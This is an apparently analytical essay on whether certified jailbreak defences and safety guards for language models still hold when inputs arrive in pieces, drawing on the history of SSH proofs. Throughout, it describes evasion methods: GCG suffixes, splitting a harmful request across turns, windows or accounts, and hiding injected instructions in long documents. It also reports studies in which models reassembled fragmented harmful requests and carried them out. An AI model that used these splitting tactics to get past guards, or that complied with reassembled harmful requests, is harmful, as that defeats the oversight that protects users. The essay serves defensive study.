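# Do safety guarantees for AI systems hold when inputs and outputs arrive in pieces?

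## What does a safety guarantee assume about the way a system is used?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system satisfies some safety property for every input in a stated set, or with a stated probability. Researchers mostly prove or measure such guarantees on one complete input and one complete output. But deployed systems show answers while still writing them, read long documents in pieces, and hold conversations that run over many messages and sometimes several accounts. Delivery in pieces is called fragmentation, and whether a guarantee still holds under it depends on what the guarantee assumes.

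### How a request travels

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. The model draws each token at random from a distribution that depends on the request and on everything it has written so far. *SentGuard* (2026), a proposal for checking answers while the model is still writing, writes this as $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, meaning the response so far. The model's context is the text it can use at a given moment. In a conversation, the context normally includes the earlier messages as well as the latest one.

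Operators often put a guard, a separate classifier that inspects text and can block it, on each side of the model. The request passes through the input guard to the model, and the answer passes through the output guard to the user. In the simplest arrangement, each stage starts only after the previous one finishes, so each guard checks a complete text and the user sees nothing until the last check is over. This is whole-input interaction, which cryptographers call atomic interaction.

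Waiting for the full answer before checking it is slow, and operators have good commercial reasons to avoid the delay. In the *SentGuard* design, the model writes its next sentence while the guard checks the current one, and users see only sentences that have passed. This is a reasonable compromise, but the guard is now checking an unfinished answer, and a guarantee about finished answers does not automatically apply to those checks.

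### Three grades of assurance

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A company that says its model is safe against jailbreaks could mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength.

It could mean that someone has a proof covering every input in a set. Write $f$ for the system, $X$ for the set of inputs and $A$ for the set of acceptable outputs:

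$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in A.$$

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a recent example of a guarantee that involves no sampling or probability. Its theorem is about the ordinary software through which an AI agent acts on the world, not the language model. It proves that whatever action the model emits, the software permits only effects that comply with a written policy. The proof holds however capable or hostile the model is, but Moon and Varshney state that every external effect must pass through the verified interface and that the policy must be the right one. The theorem doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or properties of content such as truthfulness. More generally, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and that the methods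 of 2025 could not deliver strong assurances of this sort about the behaviour of frontier systems.

Alternatively, the company could hold a statistical certificate. (A certificate is a guarantee computed for a particular system and input set, with a proof or a confidence level behind it.) Here the claim is that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \notin A] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\beta,$$

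where $D$ is a distribution over inputs. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes such a bound for guards. The method runs the guard on $m$ malicious examples, counts the misses, and applies a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 to get an upper limit on the true miss rate. If the guard misses nothing, the limit works out at $1-\beta^{1/m}$. With 299 examples and $\beta = 0.05$, that is just under 1%.

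The calculation requires the examples to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization* lists as its first assumption. Inputs from an attacker who has been studying the guard's behaviour do not meet this assumption.

The confidence level applies to the procedure that issues certificates, not to any individual certificate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) reports a run in which each certificate was allowed a 20% chance of being wrong. The procedure issued 89 certificates, and 3 were false. That is well within the limit, but anyone relying on one of those three still had a false certificate. A sample with no harmful outputs also doesn't show that harm is impossible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the lower end of the interval is zero in that case, which is equally consistent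 with harmful outputs never occurring and with their occurring rarely.

A single result can combine proof and sampling. *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, computes bounds for models that write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The bound on the answer is proven for a given chain, but is statistical across the chains the model produces.

Finally, the company may have only a measurement, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts (or of attacked tasks) that succeed under a stated budget and judge. This rate may accurately describe the test, but it guarantees nothing about the next input. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) stresses that the rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers elicit harm, how they score it, how they sample, and on the threat model, which states what an attacker can send,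 see and repeat, and what the defender can see.

Kaur also calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model produces no harm on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, that is little evidence about whether it fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 0.77, where 1 would be no evidence. Clean results are much more informative about more common failures. For a failure rate of 1%, 138 clean trials halve the odds against the safer hypothesis, 458 cut them to a tenth, and 299 keep the risk of a false certification below 5%.

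This is the same 299 as before, for the same reason. A measurement becomes a certificate when its trials are independent draws from the distribution that matters. The certificate's validity then depends on whether the test distribution resembles actual use, and fragmentation is one reason it might not.

### From an input to a transcript

All three statements have the same grammatical subject, a complete input $x$. What happens to them when the input comes in pieces?

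Call one user message together with the model's reply a turn, and call everything sent and received up to a given moment the transcript, $h_t = (u_1, r_1, \dots, u_t, r_t)$. An adaptive attacker chooses each message after seeing the replies to earlier ones. Such an attacker cannot be written down as an element of $X$. The right object is a strategy $\nu$, a rule that takes the transcript so far and returns the next message. The guarantee becomes

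$$\forall \nu \in N,\; \forall t \le k:\; h_t \in A^{*}.$$

The guarantee now quantifies over strategies instead of inputs. It also quantifies over time, since a single failure in $k$ turns is enough to violate it. The acceptable set has changed too, from a set of outputs $A$ to a set of transcripts $A^{*}$. Knowing $A$ does not determine $A^{*}$, because every reply in a conversation may be harmless alone even if together they give a recipe for something harmful.

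Models answer at random, so a realistic version puts a probability inside. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define the robustness of a conversation as

$$\inf_{\nu}\; \Pr\left[\text{the conversation is in a safe state after every turn } 1,\dots,k\right],$$

the worst case over all attackers who see the state of the conversation before they choose their next message.

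The word "adaptive" matters because an attacker who reads the replies can succeed more often than any script fixed in advance. Suppose a system flips a coin at its first turn and shows the result, then fails at its second turn if the user names the side that came up. A script that names a side in advance succeeds half the time, so a tester who tried every possible script would report a worst case of 50%. An attacker who reads the first reply can succeed every time. This gap disappears if a system always gives the same reply to the same transcript, because a strategy then amounts to a script, but language models as people normally run them can give different replies to the same transcript.

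A further problem for statistical certificates is that a conversation has no fixed input distribution $D$ to sample from. *TRACE* (2026) writes the risk at turn $t$ as an average over the possible conversation histories up to that point, and the distribution of those histories depends on the model's earlier replies. Retraining the model, or merely changing how it answers at turn one, therefore changes the distribution of inputs at turn five.

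Liu and colleagues say that earlier certificates cover only single inputs. Their own certificate covers multiple turns, but only if the message at each turn is within a small edit distance of a reference message (five characters in the main experiments). They state this limit plainly, and anyone who cites the result should mention it.

### A perfect filter that fails

A safety guarantee can hold without providing what people wanted from it. A simple example is a filter that blocks any message containing the letters "AB". The filter compares every adjacent pair of letters in a message, so it is guaranteed never to forward a message that contains "AB".

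A user sends "A" and then "B", and the filter correctly forwards both. If the receiving program joins them, it has "AB".

The theorem is still true, but it covers only individual messages, and nobody proved anything about the stream they form when joined. The user did not exploit a bug, and the filter is already perfectly accurate, so improving its accuracy is not a possible fix.

The filter can be fixed with one bit of memory, which records whether the last letter it forwarded was an "A". When the bit is set, the filter blocks any message that begins with "B", so the joined stream never contains "AB", however the user splits it. This changes the filter from stateless (it judges only the current message) to stateful (it also uses earlier ones). One bit is enough because the forbidden pattern has two letters. For a pattern of $n$ letters, the filter needs to remember at most the last $n-1$.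 Harmful requests have no fixed length, so we can't work out how much history a guard must keep in the same way.

The toy example is somewhat unfair to real systems, because a language model that receives "B" usually still has "A" in its context and may well detect the combination. But a guard that reads only the latest message will not, and a certificate computed for that guard applies only to the guard.

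### The SSH precedent

Cryptographers have already faced this problem. Administrators use the SSH (Secure Shell) protocol to log in to remote computers. It sends encrypted packets, each with a message authentication code, a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. In *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2004) showed that the existing mechanism was insecure, proposed modest changes, and proved that the changed versions met strong requirements of privacy and integrity. In a draft standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) applied the result to software, writing that the cryptographic part of an SSH application that made the changes would "provably resist" chosen-plaintext attacks, among others.

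In the proof, decryption takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or an error symbol. A real SSH receiver cannot work this way because the length of each packet is encrypted. The receiver has to decrypt the beginning of a packet to determine how much more data to wait for, and it can check the tag only after all the data has arrived.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into an attack in 2009. An attacker who delivered data in small amounts could watch for when the receiver gave up, which depended on secret text. Against OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of implementations at the time, the attack recovered 14 bits of text with probability $2^{-14}$ (about one in 16,000) and 32 bits with probability $2^{-18}$ (about one in 262,000). A failed attempt drops the connection. On an unmodified server, the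 researchers saw several 14-bit recoveries and no 32-bit ones in the time they had. The probabilities were low because of sanity checks that OpenSSH happened to make on the length value, and without those checks the 32-bit attack would always succeed.

Bellare and colleagues had proved four variants secure in 2002. The attack also worked on one of them, which starts each packet from a fresh random value, but not on the other three. The 2002 theorem does not distinguish the vulnerable variant from the others.

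The proof was correct, but its guarantee did not carry over to OpenSSH. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the researchers who wrote it knew that real decryption can fail in several ways. Their model nonetheless gave the attacker a single error symbol, had no length field, and did not let the attacker submit part of a ciphertext. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) says that all models of symmetric encryption at the time left out fragmented delivery. One exception is a line of work, begun in 2002, on attackers who adapt block by block, though it did not consider errors during decryption. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) says that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis, but I think that wording is inexact because the theorem itself still holds.

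Paterson and Watson then corrected the model. In their version, the receiver keeps a buffer, the attacker can add data to it in pieces of any size, the decrypted length field determines how long the receiver waits, and different failures produce different visible errors. They proved that SSH in counter mode, one of the surviving variants, is secure in this model. Because the model includes these details, the result is less general, and Paterson and Watson acknowledge that it is specific to OpenSSH.

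Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues gave the general definitions in *Security of Symmetric Encryption in the Presence of Ciphertext Fragmentation* (2012). Under these definitions, decryption takes a fragment and a stored state, and it must return the original messages however the ciphertext stream is split. Boldyreva and colleagues show that schemes which are secure when ciphertexts arrive whole can fail under these definitions. They also prove that the original confidentiality guarantee still holds if ciphertexts are encoded so that no valid one is the beginning of another, which means the receiver always knows when it has a complete one. With this encoding, any attack on the fragmented scheme yields an equally efficient attack on the original scheme, with at least the same advantage.

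This is about as good as such results get, and it depends on a marked boundary. Ciphertexts can have one, but a harmful request spread over a conversation has no symbol marking its end for a guard to detect.

Even in cryptography, the boundary has drawbacks. Marking it openly reveals packet lengths, which SSH's designers wanted to hide, and does not stop an attacker from leaving the receiver waiting for data. Boldyreva and colleagues met all these goals at once with InterMAC, a scheme that cuts messages into equal segments and authenticates each one. Albrecht, Hansen and Paterson (2019) built a practical version, *libInterMAC*, which sent up to 30% more data than existing schemes. Its speed was indistinguishable from theirs in a transfer between distant regions but clearly different on a fast local link.

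Better definitions did not by themselves fix deployed servers. The 2016 study's first scan found about a million servers still open to the 2009 attack or a variant of it, and some 20,000 open to a new attack that bypassed OpenSSH's patch. The study also corrected the 2012 definitions, extended them to integrity, and proved several newer encryption modes secure. These proofs accounted for fragmentation, but *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) found that they also assumed message counters start at zero when encryption begins, which is not true in SSH. The guarantee failed because of this unexamined assumption, and an attacker could delete packets from the start of a connection without either side noticing. An affected mode was supported by 71.6% of servers.

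### Four kinds of fragmentation

Inputs and outputs can be split in different places, and the defender's position depends on where. The toy filter helps distinguish these cases.

With chunked input, a document is too long for the guard to inspect at once, so the guard reads it one window at a time. The "A" falls at the end of one window and the "B" at the start of the next. The defender often has the entire document before the model acts on it, and can reread it or let the windows overlap. The SSH attack was harder to defend against because the attacker controlled where the data was split and got feedback between pieces.

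When output is streamed, the model produces the pieces, and the "A" appears on the user's screen before the model has generated the "B". A guard can still withhold the "B", which is enough for this pattern. If the "A" was already harmful, stopping the output then is too late because the user has already seen it.

When inputs arrive over several turns, an adaptive attacker can see the reply to "A" before deciding whether to send "B". The defender can keep the transcript, so any guard that reads it has evidence of the attack.

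When an attacker uses separate sessions or accounts, the system can't use earlier messages to judge the current one. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), which tests whether persuasion can shift models' factual answers, describes this as a stateful attacker facing a stateless target. The target's reply, $r_t = M_T(p_t)$, depends only on the current message $p_t$, while the attacker chooses $p_{t+1}$ using the full history $H_t$. An attacker can ask for "A" from one account and "B" from another, then combine the answers on a machine where the defender has no filter.

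## What has been proved about single prompts, and where does the proof need the whole prompt?

The theorem about the toy filter held for every message but did not cover the stream the messages formed. Researchers have proved similar guarantees for language models, mostly against one kind of attack. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt that a model would refuse, then adds or alters text until the model complies. In the best-known version, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program searches for a short string of tokens to append to the prompt. The string usually looks like gibberish, which helps the defender.

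### Deleting the attacker's tokens

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure built around an ordinary safety filter. The defender chooses the maximum number of tokens to delete, $d$. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version made by deleting up to $d$ tokens in a permitted way. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

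The permitted deletions depend on where the defender expects the attacker to put extra tokens. Kumar and colleagues define three attack modes, and defending against some takes far more computation than defending against others. In the table, $n$ is the length of the prompt in tokens.

| Attack mode | Where the extra tokens go | Growth in number of checks | Ways to delete exactly 3 of 1,000 tokens |
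|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | $d$ | 1 |
| Insertion | In one block, anywhere | $nd$ | 998 |
| Infusion | Anywhere, scattered | $n^d$ | 166,167,000 |

The proof is short. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let $\alpha$ be a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions of $P+\alpha$ is missing exactly the last $|\alpha|$ tokens, so it is $P$. The filter flags $P$, and the procedure therefore rejects $P+\alpha$. The same argument works in the other modes, because the list of deletions always includes the one that removes precisely the attacker's tokens. For an imperfect filter and a distribution $H$ of harmful prompts, it gives

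$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha|\le d,$$

where 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "safe".

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found $\alpha$. The defender can calculate the certified accuracy without running an attack, by testing the filter on unmodified harmful prompts. With Llama 2, a language model from 2023, as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the 520 AdvBench prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the purpose, they certified all 120 prompts in a held-out test set. By the formula in the previous section, zero misses in 120 prompts shows only that the miss rate is below 2.5%, with 95% confidence, and only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

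The theorem covers only additions to $P$, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request. The defender must also have time to run the checks. At one millisecond each, the 166,167,000 candidates in infusion mode would take about 46 hours for one prompt, and allowing a fourth deletion would add 41 billion more. In the experiments, the average time per prompt with DistilBERT rose from 0.01 seconds with no deletions to 28 seconds with up to six. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues tested no more than three deletions.

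Every check is also another chance to flag harmless text. This hardly mattered in suffix mode, where at least 97% of safe prompts passed with a limit of 20. But suppose a filter wrongly flags one shortened text in a million. On average, it would flag about 166 of the shortened texts it checks for a safe 1,000-token prompt, and one flag is enough to reject the prompt. Unless the errors cluster in a few prompts, the filter would reject almost every long message from an honest user.

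Kumar and colleagues also tried a shortcut for suffix mode that checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It detected more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no certificate because the sample may omit the one deletion that restores $P$.

### Voting over damaged copies

Randomized smoothing, a method that researchers first developed for image classifiers, doesn't try to find the attacker's tokens. The defender damages the input $x$ at random many times, runs a model $f$ on each damaged copy $z$, and takes the average:

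$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}[f(z)].$$

An attacker who changes a few tokens has limited influence on this average, because the noise overwrites those changes in some of the copies.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks. The defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each at random, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, both models from 2023. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both. The defence requires $N$ model calls for every question and makes answers somewhat worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy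 fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, which requires an assumption called $k$-instability: the attack fails if, and only if, at least $k$ characters of the attacker's string have changed. If $\alpha$ now stands for the probability that the noise changes that many in one copy, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

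Voting is powerful under this assumption. If each copy has a 90% chance of defeating the attack, ten copies together have a 99.985% chance.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* by measuring how attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2 weaken as more characters change. The success rate fell gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, they fitted the success rate after $k$ changes as $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$. The fitted curve stays above 1.3% however many characters change.

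They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters have changed. The new bound multiplies the chance that any one copy defeats the attack by $1-\varepsilon$. In their worked example, a defender who accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$ needs $k = 6$, and ten copies are typically enough for a 95% guarantee.

This clearly improves on the 2023 certificate, but $\varepsilon$ is hard to determine. The theorem requires its value for the particular string the attacker sends, while the fitted curve averages over many strings. An average of 5% could mean that every string succeeds one time in twenty, in which case voting works well. It could also mean that one string in twenty succeeds however it is damaged, in which case extra copies don't stop it.

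### The worst case as a knapsack problem

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be wary of measured success rates. Chen and colleagues built a stronger attack that optimises against the complete defended system. On 50 AdvBench prompts, it reduced the refusal rate to 0% for most defences that don't use randomness. Models defended by SmoothLLM, which uses randomness, still refused 62% to 68% of the time, but Chen and colleagues think this figure overstates their robustness, because randomness can make an attack harder to find without removing the weakness.

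They therefore also derived a lower bound that makes no assumption about how fragile attacks are. It applies to a safety detector that reads a noisy version of the prompt. The simplest case is noise that masks each token independently with probability $\beta$, against an attacker who replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all $d$ of them, and the damaged copy is then identical to one made from the original prompt. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the detector flags a damaged copy of the original. At worst, it misses every copy in which any of the attacker's tokens survive, so

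$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

Other kinds of noise require an optimisation. Every possible damaged text $z$ is treated as a knapsack item with weight $p(z\mid x)$ and value $p(z\mid x_{\text{adv}})$. The defender knows only that the texts the detector flags have total weight $p_A$. The worst detector consistent with this flags the items with the least value per unit of weight, and their total value is the guaranteed minimum. If the detector can give scores between 0 and 1, this is a fractional knapsack problem, and sorting the items by that ratio solves it exactly. If the detector can only answer yes or no, the problem becomes a 0-1 knapsack, whose bound is at least as good but can take exponentially long to compute. All the reported certificates use the fractional version. For detectors that give scores, nobody can prove a better bound from $p_A$ alone, so any improvement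 has to come from knowing more about the model.

A detector based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has long since superseded, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. This means an attacker could replace about two tokens of a harmful prompt and the detector would provably still flag it. A detector based on Llama 3 reached a radius of 6.41 tokens in a separate test that left the first ten tokens fixed and padded the end of the prompt.

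These results depend on an extremely sensitive detector. At $\beta = 0.1$, the noise masks two given tokens together only 1% of the time, so the masking bound can use only 1% of the damaged copies. To certify anything from that 1%, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at $4.6\times10^{-5}$, so the detector rejects a prompt if it would flag more than about one damaged copy in 22,000. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average certified radius fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but say that this does not establish the false-alarm rate in general use. Each certificate also took a million samples.

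The method is not the only reason the radius is small. If someone replaces enough of the important words in a harmful request, it stops being harmful, and a detector should no longer flag it. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that this limits the radius on AdvBench to 2.12 tokens on average, barely above what they certified. Longer prompts allow a larger radius. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama 3 reached only about 7.

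### Certificates for other kinds of edit

The knapsack bounds count replacements, and Chen and colleagues state that they do not cover insertions or deletions. *AdaptDel*, a smoothing method by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), covers all three kinds of edit. It deletes tokens at random, and deletes a larger share of longer texts. Deletion is enough to cover all three because two texts that differ by a few edits share a long subsequence, so random deletions can reduce both to the same shorter text. On four classification tasks, including spam and unreliable news, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on jailbreaks, and they acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for the difference in meaning.

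Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) address jailbreaks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method keeps the system's instructions and chat template fixed, shows the model a random sample of $k$ tokens from the user's text, and takes a vote over many samples. They also train the model to handle the missing words. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

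However, the certificate has a flaw. Let $P_0$ be the probability that a sample contains none of the attacker's $r$ changed tokens, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the leading verdict and the runner-up. Cheng and colleagues certify $r$ changes whenever $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$. Suppose the model sees a three-token text one token at a time, and all three votes are for refusal. For two changes, $P_0 = 1/3$, so the condition holds and the method issues a certificate. But an attacker who changes two tokens can flip two of the three votes, which changes the verdict. The condition should be $p_A - p_B > 2(1-P_0)$, which certifies only one change here. The error affects the claim of a proof, but not the measured drop in attack success.

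### One prompt in two messages

Suppose a harmful prompt $P$ consists of two halves, $A$ and $B$. A user sends $A$, receives a reply $R$, and then sends $B$.

If erase-and-check examines one message at a time, it tries its deletions on $A$ and later on $B$. The proof requires one of the shortened texts to be $P$. Both halves are shorter than $P$, and deletion only makes them shorter, so no value of $d$ can produce $P$ and the theorem doesn't apply. The filter may still flag one of the halves, but the 92% figure doesn't apply to this conversation because it is a result about a text that the filter never received.

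Smoothing can be more misleading. The certificates of Huang and colleagues guarantee that small edits will not change a classifier's verdict, whatever the verdict is. If the classifier labels $B$ safe, the defender may obtain a valid certificate that this label is stable. SmoothLLM's guarantee does not apply either, because its theorem assumes a fragile string attached to a complete request, and here there is no such string. Its judge also labels one answer at a time, and each answer may be harmless by itself.

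In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences against complete prompts that fall outside the assumptions of these proofs. They used 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent text that was harmful because of its meaning, so there was no short string to remove. Having erase-and-check delete more tokens did not change the attack success rate, and SmoothLLM's character changes raised it. Nobody had tuned the prompts against these defences.

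A defender could instead check the joined transcript, $A + R + B$. Deleting $R$ restores $P$, so the insertion-mode theorem applies if $R$ and any markers between the turns fit within $d$ tokens. The suffix-mode theorem doesn't apply, because $R$ is in the middle. The model's reply therefore counts toward a limit meant for the attacker's tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested insertion mode with limits of up to 30 tokens, but an ordinary reply can run to several hundred.

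Raising the limit greatly increases the number of checks. In a 1,000-token transcript, there are 180,100 ways to delete one block of up to 200 tokens. If the user splits the prompt across three messages, there are two replies to remove and about 13 billion possible pairs of blocks. Infusion mode is impractical because it already needs 166,167,000 checks for three tokens.

Smoothing does no better on the joined text. The knapsack bounds compare texts of equal length, so they don't cover a transcript that adds a reply of even one token. The certificates of Huang and colleagues allow insertions, but the edit distance from $P$ to the transcript is at least the length of $R$, so the certified radius would have to be at least that large to cover the transcript.

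The defender knows exactly where each reply begins and ends, so erase-and-check can leave out the replies and examine the user's messages joined together. If the user has split $P$ word for word, the joined messages are $P$, and the original guarantee applies again with almost no extra computation. Any unrelated text the user adds still counts towards $d$, and a conversation too long for the filter's window has to be inspected in pieces, which is a further problem.

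But people seldom repeat themselves word for word in conversation. The second message may refer to something in $R$ without restating it, so the user's messages never contain $P$, even after deletions. Leaving out $R$ then removes text needed to understand the second message. Keeping $R$ may let the filter understand the request, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because its proof needs a complete harmful prompt somewhere in the text. Liu and colleagues avoid this requirement by combining bounds for separate turns, but they have to make assumptions about how one turn affects the next.

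## Does checking every piece of a long input check the whole?

A guard can judge a long conversation or document as a whole only if the text fits in its context window. Many guards are small classifiers with small windows. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, has a window of 512 tokens, while a research paper can run to more than 10,000. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

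### One score per window

Suppose a guard gives each window $w_i$ a score $s(w_i)$. The operator needs a single decision about the whole input, and the usual rule is to keep the highest score and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{flag the input if } \max_i s(w_i) \ge \tau.$$

A checker can flag the whole input if any window of it is flagged. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combined segments this way in one of its experiments. This rule is sensible when the harmful text is all in one place.

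Checking each window separately fails when the harm depends on text in two windows. Suppose one page of a medical record prescribes penicillin, and a much later page records an allergy to it. Many harmless records contain one of these pages without the other. To avoid flagging those records, the guard must score both pages below $\tau$. But then the highest score in the dangerous record is also below $\tau$, so the guard passes it. This is true of any function that scores windows separately, so a more accurate one would not help.

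Adding the scores doesn't help either. Let $a$ be the score of the prescription page and $b$ the score of the allergy page. A record that contains the same page twice is harmless, so both $2a$ and $2b$ must be below the threshold $\tau$. Then $a + b < \tau$, and the dangerous record, which contains both pages, passes again.

The guard has to carry more information than a score from one window to the next. If it listed the drugs and allergies on each page, a second step could compare the lists. Like the toy filter's one bit of memory, this fix requires the designer to know in advance what to record.

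### What overlap buys

Operators can also make neighbouring windows overlap. If each window holds $W$ tokens and shares $o$ of them with the next, a new window starts every $W-o$ tokens. Every contiguous passage of up to $o+1$ tokens then lies entirely inside some window, but a longer one may not. The worst case is a passage that begins on the last token before a new window starts, because the current window has only $o+1$ tokens left, including that one.

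With $W = 512$ and an overlap of, say, 128, the guarantee covers passages of up to 129 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. Some longer passages will also fit. For a passage of $L$ tokens, with $L$ between $o+1$ and $W$, the share of starting positions that work is

$$\frac{W-L+1}{W-o}.$$

For 200 tokens this is 82%, which may be good enough for text placed at random, but an attacker who controls the position can choose from the other 18%.

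A larger overlap between windows guarantees that longer passages appear whole in at least one window, but it requires more windows. With 512-token windows, a 10,000-token document takes 20 windows with no overlap and 26 with an overlap of 128 tokens. Guaranteeing coverage of 400-token passages takes 85. Overlap doesn't help when two pieces are more than 512 tokens apart, because no window can contain both.

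As with erase-and-check, more checks mean more false alarms. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless windows, and its errors were independent, it would flag 23% of harmless documents with 26 windows and 57% of those with 85. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured a similar effect in AI agents, where a detector screens each output the agent receives from an external tool and a single flag stops the task. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks, even though the tasks had only about 3.5 outputs each.

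Even when a passage lies inside a window, the guard may miss it among the surrounding text. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in one of Liu's tests, but only as short prompts. When those 53 instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of them, slightly below the 55.8% it detected for instructions that were not in its training data.

Hidden instructions are harder to detect in longer documents. For *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues hid instructions in papers, CVs, code changes and email threads that ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Most detectors either flagged far too many harmless documents or missed far too many attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the attacks but flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless documents, depending on the document type. In the other study, where the tool outputs were much shorter, it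 flagged at most 0.6% of harmless ones.

### Does the main model fill the gap?

The main model can usually read far more text than its guard, so it might refuse a request that the guard let through. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), using 15 models and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They spread the content of each request over two to four fragments, none of which stated the full request, and placed the fragments among unrelated text from books. The input ended with a neutral question that a model could answer only by combining the fragments. In a control condition, the text contained the full original request.

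An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of responses that scored below 5, the score for fully carrying out the harmful request. A partly harmful response therefore counts as safe, which makes the ratio generous to the models. The averages were:

| Surrounding text | Request stated in full | Request spread over fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
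| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Most of the drop occurred even without surrounding text. Given only a few fragments and a question, the models still carried out 45% of the requests. Adding long text widened the gap between the two conditions from 44 percentage points to 53.

The models could put the fragments together. When Fu and colleagues split harmless goals in the same way, GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed at least 95% of them in every condition. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed all the harmless goals, but its safety ratio on harmful goals was 40%.

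A further experiment varied the distance between fragments in texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. For GPT-oss-120b, the safety ratio averaged 86.1% when the fragments were adjacent, but keeping them within a quarter of the text (67.6%) was no better than scattering them throughout it (68.0%). For the smaller GPT-oss-20b, the ratio barely changed, averaging 73.8% for adjacent fragments, 72.6% for those within a quarter of the text and 72.3% for scattered ones.

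GPT-oss-120b failed on 13.9% of requests when the fragments were adjacent and 32.0% when they were scattered, which suggests that separation accounts for about 18 of the 32 percentage points. For GPT-oss-20b, separation seems to account for less than 2 of 28 points. A larger window would do little for a model like GPT-oss-20b, because it fails almost as often when the fragments are side by side.

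In 53.7% of the 300 sets of fragments, a second model detected some sign of harm in at least one fragment. A guard that scored each fragment separately would have had nothing to flag in the other 46.3%.

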